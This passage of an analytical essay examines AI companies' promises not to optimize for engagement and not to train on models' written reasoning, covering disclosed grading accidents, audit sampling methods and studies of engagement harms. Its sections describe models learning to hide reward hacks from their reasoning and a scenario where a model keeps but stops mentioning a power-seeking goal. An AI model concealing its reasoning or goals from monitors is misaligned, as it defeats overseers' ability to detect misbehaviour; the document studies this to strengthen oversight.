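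She describes OpenAI's principle as forbidding it to optimize engagement "solely to generate more advertising revenue." The word "solely" does not appear in OpenAI's published sentence about time spent. If people inside the company read the principle her way, they could approve a change that kept users chatting longer whenever they had a second reason, such as keeping up with Google, and they could usually find one.

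OpenAI's executives have defended the ads mostly on other grounds. Asad Awan, who helps lead the advertising work, argued on the company's podcast that ads determine who gets to use the best AI, according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). That is a good reply to people who want to ban ads, but Hitzig agrees that ads can widen access. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, promised to maintain trust and asked critics to "give us a few months," according to AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*. He also called the rollout "an iterative process," but Hitzig is worried about the later iterations.

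OpenAI risks losing paying customers if it breaks its promises to them. Fidji Simo, who signed the January principles, wrote that the company's long-term focus was on products people value enough to pay for, and that its subscription and business sales were already strong. This gives OpenAI a reason to keep promises when users would notice a breach, such as its promise to label ads clearly. The reason is weaker for its promise not to optimize for time spent, because customers can't leave over a launch decision they never hear about. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises a similar problem about answers, asking how users could trust a model that a company had trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, but users can't check this because they see only the answers.

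Hitzig rejects the choice between ads and high prices, and makes three proposals.

- Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- A company that sells ads would answer to an independent board, including experts and representatives of its users. The board's decisions would be binding on which conversations advertisers can target, what counts as a material change of policy and what the company must tell users.
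- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data. She cites MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

The surcharge would weaken the motive for advertising, but a lab would still compete for users. The cooperative would give people power over their conversations. That power matters for targeted ads but much less for a metric like daily users, which a company can compute without reading the conversations.

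The board Hitzig proposes comes closest to enforcing a promise about engagement. She points out that German law gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and that Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, though critics question how effective that body is. A board that could define a material change might have objected when OpenAI removed clicks from its wording between August and January. But the powers she lists concern data and disclosure. To find out whether OpenAI optimizes for time spent, the board would also need the A/B test results and OpenAI's reasons for launching or rejecting each change.

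## The promise not to train on a model's written reasoning

The best-known promise never to train on a signal covers a model's written reasoning, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally exposed that reasoning to graders. Such a promise should be one of the easier negative commitments to keep and to check, because a lab can log exactly what each grader receives, and anyone with the logs can look up whether a given signal was included. Launch decisions are harder to audit because they depend partly on what executives were thinking.

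Labs read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But the reasoning is good evidence only if nobody has trained the model to write reasoning that scores well. If a grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it, and someone reading the reasoning afterward can't tell which.

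### What the three companies have said

OpenAI has made the strongest promise of this kind. Its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* cites an "ongoing commitment" not to put optimization pressure "directly" on the written reasoning, often called the chain of thought (CoT), of its "frontier" models. The word "directly" leaves room for indirect pressure, such as choosing between two finished models by how their reasoning reads, and "frontier" excludes less advanced models. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, a narrower assurance about GPT-5, which ruled out direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. A lab could truthfully give this assurance while still rewarding reasoning for being tidy or polite.

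Anthropic was slower to take a position. In autumn 2025 it published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The card had a section on how faithful the model's reasoning was but nothing on whether Anthropic had trained on that reasoning. Anthropic addressed the question in its next card, for Claude Haiku 4.5, then left it out of the one for Opus 4.5. On December 5, 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph clarifying that it had "continued our practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought." A practice is weaker than a commitment because a company can change it for the next model without breaking a promise.

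Google had made no public statement on the subject by autumn 2025. A year later, Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and illustrated why with an accident of Google's own.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of written reasoning, which they thought might be fragile. They wrote as individuals, so the recommendation doesn't bind any company.

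### The accidents

Most of these accidents were found in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. The smaller of Anthropic's two technical errors affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed it and disclosed it in the system card.

The larger error was in the same model, and Anthropic missed it for longer. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which estimate how good a response is. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's account does not explain how the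 company found the error.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, discusses both errors in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and adds an earlier case. Graders also saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to its staff whether it wanted to avoid this. This failure differs from a bug because no test can check compliance with a rule that nobody has settled on.

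OpenAI found its error by building a system that detects training on reasoning and running it on past training runs. Some of the graders, which were language models that scored transcripts, had also been given the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader was used in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it is unclear whether that figure covers all the reinforcement learning or only one portion of it.

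The breach was awkward because it affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI named when it restated its commitment as the first model whose system card would report a new measure related to monitoring reasoning. Outsiders did not notice the breach either. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. Redwood follows the subject closely and had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into it, but it could not see the error from outside.

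Google's accident happened in a small training run that was not part of any product. Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut the designers did not intend) to the model's reasoning as well. Google later analyzed the same run to measure the effects. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

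If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. These are only two runs, but they are good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

| Accident | Extent | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|
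| Anthropic's smaller error | Under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6 | Not explained in the accounts above |
| Anthropic's larger error | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview; Redwood gives the same figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Not explained in Anthropic's account of the error |
| OpenAI's error | 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with other models also affected | An automated scan of past training runs |
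| Google's misapplied penalty | One small run, outside any product | Analysis of an existing run revealed the effect |

Google's penalty targeted the behavior that the reasoning would have revealed. The graders at Anthropic and OpenAI had access to the reasoning but were mostly scoring something else, so the reasoning may have had little effect on their scores. Anthropic does not know whether its error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it considers some effect plausible. It found that the model solved mathematics problems just as well with a paraphrase in place of its original reasoning, which suggests that the words mean what they appear to mean. But that test covers only one subject, and it can't show what the model has stopped writing down.

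### Sampling what the grader receives

Redwood Research thinks that one person at Anthropic could have noticed the company's larger error with a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of weeks to build. Redwood admits these are an outsider's guesses, but the arithmetic supports the first.

The simplest test is sampling. A checker draws a random set of the exact inputs that graders received during training and looks for reasoning in them. If a share p of all inputs contains reasoning, the chance that n random inputs all look clean is

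P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

For an exposure of 8% and a sample of 100, this is 0.92 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.02%.

| Share of inputs with reasoning | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's error) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's smaller error) | 99% | About 30,000 |

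Thirty thousand transcripts are too many for a person to read, but a program could search them. The lab already has the reasoning stored, so the program only has to check whether the same text appears in the grader's input.

Checkers also need fewer samples if they know where to look. Suppose exposures make up 0.01% of a run and all occur in its last 1%. The rate there is 1%, so about 300 samples from that part would give a 95% chance of catching one. Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on the parts of training that most influence the final model, such as the end. A checker could also go through the environments, which are sets of tasks the model practices on, each with its own scoring method. If an environment's code exposes the reasoning in every episode, one sample from each environment is enough to find the problem.

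Sampling has practical weaknesses. The person reading the inputs has to know that reasoning shouldn't be there, and that may not have been clear at Anthropic. Redwood speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Sampling is also harder before the first run of a new model, when a lab may not yet have a representative set of environments. If an outside auditor does the sampling, the lab must not be able to choose which logs to hand over.

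### Altering only the reasoning

A checker can also change the reasoning in a random episode, independently of everything else, and see whether the score changes, as Redwood proposes.

1. Take a finished episode and have the grader score it several times without any changes, to learn how much its scores vary anyway.
2. Replace the reasoning with different text, and leave the task, the model's actions and its final answer exactly as they were.
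3. Run the whole scoring process again, the same number of times.
4. Repeat this for many episodes, and compare the changes in score with the variation from step 1.

If the scores move by more than that variation, the grader is using the reasoning, by the same definition under which Lantern's old ranking formula failed. The number of episodes needed depends on how consistent the grader is. Suppose the reasoning affects the score in 1% of episodes. If the grader always gives the same score to the same input, 300 altered episodes give a 95% chance of seeing a change. If it gives the same input a different score 3% of the time, the checker has to distinguish a 3% rate of change from a rate of about 4%. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result then requires more than 5,000 comparisons with altered reasoning and as many with unchanged reasoning.

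Some of the replacement text should contain admissions of cheating. A grader might ignore ordinary reasoning but mark down any such admission, and it would pass the test if the checker only swapped in other ordinary reasoning.

Sampling and intervention can give different results for the same grader. Sampling can show that reasoning reached the grader, even if it had no effect on the score, while intervention tests whether the reasoning changed the score. Intervention can also catch a leak that a text search would miss, such as a step that summarizes the reasoning in new words before scoring. Sampling suits a promise that no grader will receive the reasoning. OpenAI's promise is about optimization pressure, so intervention comes closer to testing it, but it can miss a small effect that adds up over a very long training run.

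### Redwood's review of OpenAI's evidence

When OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its post about the accident, the main question was whether such small effects had added up. OpenAI had concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have done much damage, and Redwood reviewed the case for that conclusion. The review is a useful example of outside checking because it separates what the evidence shows from what readers have to take on trust.

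OpenAI compared graders that could see the model's reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as pairs of graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Redwood Research accepts that this rules out a large effect from seeing the reasoning. But Redwood considers it plausible that a small change in wording makes graders disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison cannot rule out an effect of 1%.

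OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, which measures how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI described experiments in which it put pressure on a model's reasoning to see how much was needed to change it. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and this amount of pressure was not enough to change the properties that OpenAI looked at. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but is less sure about rare ones, because training may change different features of the text at different speeds.

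The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. To explain the remaining concern, the review describes a scenario, consistent with all the published evidence, in which the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader penalizes it only in those. Over time the model stops mentioning the goal but keeps it, and the monitorability score stays the same because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that training suppressed mentions of this goal or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do damage, though the larger loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

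How plausible this is depends on the amount of training. In the scenario, the grader penalizes the model in 0.1% of the affected episodes, which are 1.5% of the total, so the penalty applies in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high here but correct for a grader influenced in 1% of affected episodes.) Redwood guesses the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The scenario would then affect 150 million tokens, and a grader influenced 1% of the time would affect 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks the larger figure could be more training than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure spoils reasoning.

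OpenAI knows the real figure but withheld it as commercially sensitive. Redwood calls the figure the most important fact missing from the post. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They were more forthcoming on other points, and after reading an early version of the review, they added answers to all of its most important questions.

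Redwood then gives three verdicts, depending on how far a reader trusts OpenAI.

| How the reader treats missing information | Verdict on OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Assumes that it would support OpenAI | Very reasonable |
| Ignores any claim that comes without evidence | Somewhat weaker |
| Assumes that OpenAI reported selectively in order to persuade | "Absolutely not convincing" |

The last assumption seems reasonable even though OpenAI found its own mistake and published it when it could have kept quiet. Redwood praises OpenAI for the disclosure, but a company can be honest about an accident and still choose the most reassuring evidence about its consequences. People want outside checks mainly for cases in which they can't rely on the company's good faith, and OpenAI's evidence was not enough for those cases.

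OpenAI could provide more evidence without giving away secrets. Redwood asked for the average difference between the scores from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of scores during training. This ratio would indicate how much of the reward came from the reasoning without revealing how much computing power OpenAI used. An outsider would still need the scale of training to work out the total pressure, but OpenAI could give that figure to a reviewer in confidence.

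### Why compliance may not be enough

A lab could pass all of these tests and still have a model whose reasoning reveals little. Training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, even if no grader sees the reasoning. A model that learns to write careful, presentable answers may then write its reasoning the same way. Redwood suspects that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did, because those models do not sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes think in the answer itself.

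Models also inherit habits from earlier models. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text that older ones produced, so an error in one generation could affect the next even after engineers have fixed the code. Anthropic lists a related case as a deliberate exception to its practice. Some of Mythos Preview's training examples came from transcripts of previous models, and the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. The filters did not score Mythos Preview's own reasoning, but they may have selected more transcripts whose reasoning looked good.

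The people who run the training can have a similar effect. Anthropic does not train directly against its monitors, but it sometimes changes its training because of what they find. If a lab kept making changes until a monitor that reads reasoning stopped raising alarms, it could end up selecting for reasoning that doesn't set off the monitor, much as launch decisions can select for return visits. Anthropic tries to avoid this by looking for the root cause of each problem and by not using its outermost layer of monitoring to develop fixes.

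Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's written reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture of how it thinks, and cites studies in which models left out unflattering information. Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on the reasoning, which may explain why protecting it was not a top priority.

For these reasons, Redwood Research warns activists and lab staff against focusing too much on preventing training on reasoning. The warning seems right for a leak of 1.5%, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the whole promise. Google's run shows how much a direct penalty can change in one round of training, and a lab that kept its promise would at least avoid changes of that kind.

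The monitorability of a model's reasoning is also a poor guide to whether a lab has kept its promise. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research program. Yet its model card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. That decline could have happened without any training on reasoning. The score for GPT-5.4 Thinking, however, held steady despite an actual breach of the promise.

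## Whether such promises make users safer

Companies usually present these promises as protection for the people who use their products. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Pursuing the quantity harms users.
2. A company that gives up the quantity as a target will pursue it less.
3. The company will keep its word even when that costs money.
4. So the promise makes users safer.

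For written reasoning, Google's accidental penalty is fairly direct evidence for the first premise, because the model then failed to mention far more of its hacks. The evidence on engagement is harder to interpret, partly because many studies measure how much people use a product rather than what its maker optimized for.

### Heavy use and optimization

OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, though this may be because lonely people chat more.

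To get around this problem, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. A randomly chosen half gave them up for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. Emotional state and broader well-being did not measurably change. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends and colleagues their questions instead.

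Using a chatbot could have this effect even if nobody had optimized it for engagement. The benefit of stopping also did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day. A promise about time spent might therefore do little for this kind of loneliness, because a two-minute exchange with AI can replace a chat with a colleague just as a longer exchange can.

Studies of the algorithm itself test the first premise more directly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking put first and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about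 those opponents afterward, and they did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets. But these are reactions to single tweets, and they may not last.

Four randomized experiments followed people for longer. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned X users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, most of which favored posts that bridge political divides. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a chatbot's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner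 and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with others, including a neutral one.

| Experiment | People and length | Main changes | No significant change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 for seven weeks | With the algorithm switched on, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations and political attitudes moved 0.12 in a conservative direction | Well-being, polarization |
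| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 for six months | With the alternative rankings, polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations | Well-being, news knowledge |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks | The relationship-seeking chatbot scored 7.4 points higher out of 100 for being engaging, and 6.0 higher for sadness when conversations ended | Emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 for three weeks | With the flattering chatbot, satisfaction with real social contact was 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 | Time spent with other people |

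Whether the shift on X was harmful depends on one's politics, though users had not asked for it. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following in the chronological feed. So even if a company keeps a promise to stop optimizing, some earlier effects may remain.

Under the alternative rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, and participants reported more negative experiences overall. Less time spent is therefore an unreliable sign that a feed has improved.

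The chatbot experiments did not optimize for engagement, but they varied traits that a lab optimizing for it would probably select. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one over a neutral and a challenging one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people initially rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, while people grew sadder about conversations ending. A short A/B test would detect most of the early appeal and little of what came later. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given the relationship-seeking version, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern comes from survey answers and is not a diagnosis, but a lab with millions of users should still worry about it.

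A skeptic can point out that none of the experiments that measured general well-being found that the algorithm or the chatbot's manner had harmed it. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, platforms reported that changes to their ranking rarely affect such broad measures, even in large, long experiments, although the changes can reduce specific harms, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

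But these experiments are too small to detect severe harms that affect few people. In the sample that OpenAI staff used to estimate emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 2,028 participants would include one or two such people, while ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include 560,000. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, and no published trial could show whether optimizing for engagement makes these symptoms more common. There is decent evidence for the first premise for particular harms, such as anger and attachment, but little for a general loss of well-being.

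### A bonus for one task out of two

A well-known economic argument supports the second premise. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that employers often pay fixed wages, even when they could measure and reward at least part of the work, because most jobs involve several tasks that compete for a worker's attention. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and writing. Home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although the date is easy to check, because a builder in a hurry may neglect the careful work and helpful advice that the owner can't measure.

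In their model, the worker doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and both tasks are equally tiring per hour. Suppose a designer at Lantern, the invented video app, doesn't mind working up to 40 hours a week. If she works t hours, where t is more than 40, the discomfort costs her the equivalent of (t − 40)² dollars. She spends m hours on features that raise minutes watched and the remaining q hours on things Lantern can't measure, such as whether viewers feel good the next morning about how they spent their evening. Her week is worth 10√m + 20√q to Lantern, in arbitrary units.

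| How Lantern pays her | Hours on minutes | Hours on unmeasured quality | Value to Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 8 | 32 | 141 |
| Salary plus $20 for each hour's worth of added minutes | 50 | 0 | 71 |

On salary alone, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she accepts the split her manager asks for. The best split is 8 hours on minutes and 32 on quality. With the bonus, she stops working on quality because it earns her nothing extra. She keeps working on minutes until another hour would cost her $20 in discomfort, which happens at 50 hours. If each hour adds the same number of minutes, Lantern's dashboard shows a gain more than six times as large, but the value of her work has halved. A smaller bonus would shorten her week but would not bring back the work on quality. Real designers take some pride in their work, so the shift would be less extreme.

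The model supports dropping a goal for minutes, but it is limited as an argument for user safety because it assumes the employer values the unmeasured work. If Lantern places no value on viewers' sleep, the bonus does the company no harm, and a salaried designer will still raise minutes when her manager asks. Lawsuits and cancelled subscriptions can make a company pay for the harm it does, as Meta's settlement with the states did, but usually late and only in part.

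The argument also doesn't support replacing one measurable goal with another. If Lantern starts paying the designer for daily visits, she will spend her 50 hours on increasing them. OpenAI disclaimed time spent as a goal in August 2025, but by October it had a goal for daily users, so the unmeasured work may have gained little from the change.

The model supports promises about staff goals better than promises about ranking. A designer on a fixed wage still does 40 hours of sensible work without a bonus, but a ranking algorithm cannot order videos without an objective.

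### What makes a promise costly to break

The third premise depends on what a company loses by breaking its word. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it does not bind the speaker and the speaker loses nothing by sending it. Listeners can believe cheap talk when the speaker wants the same outcome they do, but they have less reason to believe it when the speaker would gain by misleading them.

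If money is all that matters, a company keeps a promise when

G < p·L,

where G is the gain from breaking it, p is the chance that someone finds out, and L is the loss if they do. Four common forms of promise affect different parts of this inequality.

| Form of promise | What discourages a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Bad publicity, and perhaps a regulator's attention | The company can reword it overnight |
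| Business model without advertising | The company earns less from extra time spent, so G is smaller | Subscriptions still reward return visits, and the model can change |
| Contract | Damages or a court order, so L is larger | The other side has to discover the breach and prove it |
| Charter provision | Removing it normally takes a shareholder vote | Users usually can't enforce it, and a controlling shareholder may be able to remove it |

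Suppose Lantern could make an extra $10 million by secretly ranking videos by minutes again, and a contract sets a penalty of $100 million. The expected penalty exceeds the gain if the chance of discovery is above 10%. At 2%, the expected penalty is only $2 million, so cheating pays. If Lantern stopped selling ads, and this cut the gain from cheating to $1 million, keeping the promise would pay even at 2%.

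When outsiders are unlikely to notice a broken promise, reducing the temptation to break it is more useful than raising the penalty. Anthropic's promise not to sell ads helps in this way, since a breach would be obvious and keeping the promise weakens the motive to break other promises in ways users can't see. It helps less where customers pay by usage, because the company still earns more when they use the product more.

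A promise in a blog post also has some value. Employees can see launch decisions that users can't, and several of them told reporters about OpenAI's choice of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. A public promise makes such a leak more damaging and helps staff argue inside the company. The testers who objected to HH had little more than a feeling to set against the good test results that OpenAI relied on. If the company had already promised publicly not to try to hold people's attention, they could have quoted the promise, though they might still have lost.

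### Refusing to measure can hide harm

A company might keep such a promise by deleting the measurement, but some protections for users depend on it. For example, OpenAI's break reminders in ChatGPT, which read "You've been chatting a while," depend on session length.

Anthropic's usage dashboard needs months of records. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a page where people can review up to a year of their chats, set quiet hours and schedule a reminder to take a break. The company plans to add a view of time spent. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, the page shows a user's most active day, peak hour and number of conversations, and draws on the same stored chat history as Claude's memory feature. It leaves out incognito chats and activity in Claude Code, so someone who programs with Claude all night could look like a light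 user.

Both tools are mild. The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* points out that users can dismiss Anthropic's reminders, and that the dashboard asks users what they would rather do themselves, then offers to let them talk it over with Claude. But a company that kept no records of use could not offer either tool.

A company might also prefer not to know whether its product does harm, which psychologists and economists call strategic ignorance. In the standard experiment, from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people chose between two options that paid them $6 or $5. In the basic version, they could see that the $6 option gave another participant $1, while the $5 option gave that participant $5. In another version, they did not know which option was better for the other person but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many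 did not click, and people chose selfishly more often than when they could see the consequences from the start.

Someone who cared only about being fair would have clicked. The experiment suggests that some people act generously to avoid feeling or looking bad, and take an excuse not to when they get one. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result under double-blind conditions in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

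Shared responsibility has a similar effect. In another version of the experiment, which Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes, a third person lost out only if two people both chose selfishly, and each of them became much more likely to do so. Members of a launch committee can have both excuses, since they share the decision and may not have seen any figures on harm. Unlike the students in the experiment, who had six dollars at stake, companies also have lawyers, who may worry that any research on harm will end up in court, as Meta's did. If Instagram had never tested hidden likes, the states would have had no revenue estimate to use as evidence.

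Clear cases of companies suppressing research are hard to document from outside. The 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting findings about teenagers' safety may be one. OpenAI's conduct in early 2025 looks more like neglect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The company had some warning, because employees had argued since 2020 about emotionally vulnerable people using its technology. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still launching models without one in 2025. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT,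 three of whom died.

A promise to stop measuring could thus please privacy advocates and a company's lawyers at the same time, and leave users worse off.

### Keeping the number for safety only

A company can answer this objection by barring the number from its goals and using it only for safety monitoring. That monitoring must be able to stop a harmful launch, or it won't protect users. Lantern, for example, could block any release that raises viewing after 2 a.m. by more than 2%, but never count a rise in viewing in a release's favor or a fall against it. The promise "We do not use minutes watched" would then be false, because Lantern would use them to block releases, but "We never use minutes watched to increase viewing" could be true.

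Lantern would also have to decide who sees the number. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that workers don't neglect the second kind for the first. By the same reasoning, Lantern should not ask the designers who work on growth to also look after viewers' sleep. A separate safety team could hold the detailed records and tell the designers only whether a release had passed. The team would need the authority to stop a launch, and its members' pay could not depend on growth.

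Minutes may also be the wrong thing to monitor. Zhao and colleagues found no link between the time people spent with AI each day and the loneliness it caused, so a team that watched only for long sessions would have missed that loneliness. Monitoring distress is better but requires a lot of data. Suppose a new version of a chatbot doubled the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%. An A/B test would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the share rose by only a tenth, the test would need about 2.4 million in each group, although for ChatGPT that rise would mean 56,000 more people with possible signs. Software would also have to search private conversations for signs of distress, which some users would mind more than having their sessions timed.

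Some developers already use partial versions of this separation. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose training combined several signals so that retention alone earned no reward. A rise in distress or complaints would have stopped the experiment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), by contrast, describes another chatbot whose developers treated engagement gains as the "primary indicators of success" in every A/B test.

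*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter rule, at least on paper. The developers built a model to predict whether users would come back within six hours, and used it to choose which versions of a chatbot to test but "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure." The predictions can still influence what gets launched, because they affect which versions are tested. Suppose a lab has 100 candidate versions and tests the ten with the highest predicted return rates. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, those ten will on average be nearly 0.9 standard deviations better at bringing people back than the average of all 100. A launch committee that never looked at return visits would still be choosing from those ten. To prevent this influence, the rule would have to cover the choice of what to test as well as the choice of what to launch.

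Anthropic also promises a separation, saying that the information and insights in a user's dashboard "aren't used for any other purpose." This covers the summary but not the chat history behind it, which Claude's memory feature already uses. The promise would protect users more if it also covered counts of visits and hours that Anthropic computes from its own records, because a product team could get the same numbers from those records without opening the dashboard.

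## What a product's behavior reveals about its objective

Outsiders can observe what a product does, even though they cannot see which numbers its team looks at. An outside audit is a check that uses only what any user or researcher can observe. Researchers have four main ways to carry one out.

| Method | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to behavior that the researcher controls exactly | How real people react, and whether the company treats suspected bots differently |
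| Data donated by users | What real people's feeds contain | The feeds of people who don't volunteer |
| Browser experiments on real feeds | How people respond when an extension reorders their posts | Why the platform chose the original order, and any posts it never sent |
| Scripted conversations with chatbots | How a chatbot replies to a fixed message | Whether real users stay longer or come back |

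The *Wall Street Journal* investigated TikTok with test accounts in 2021, and the Mozilla Foundation crowdsourced a study of YouTube's recommendations the same year. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings in a browser experiment.

Each method covers only the part of a product that it tests. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) counts at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and describes them as separate technical products, so finding no problem on the homepage is little evidence about autoplay. The report advises auditors to turn a broad worry into a hypothesis that names the person affected, the harm and the part of the platform involved. The same advice works for a promise. "Lantern ignores watch time" is too vague to test, but an auditor can check in an afternoon whether a new account that finishes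 long videos gets more of them on its home feed.

### Changing one thing at a time

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sorts audit measures into three kinds. Associational measures describe patterns in observed data, such as which videos are popular. Interventional measures record what happens when the auditor changes something. Counterfactual measures estimate what a user would have seen if they had behaved differently in the past, and are the hardest to obtain.

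For a promise about watch time, the useful quantity is interventional:

P(A | do(O)),

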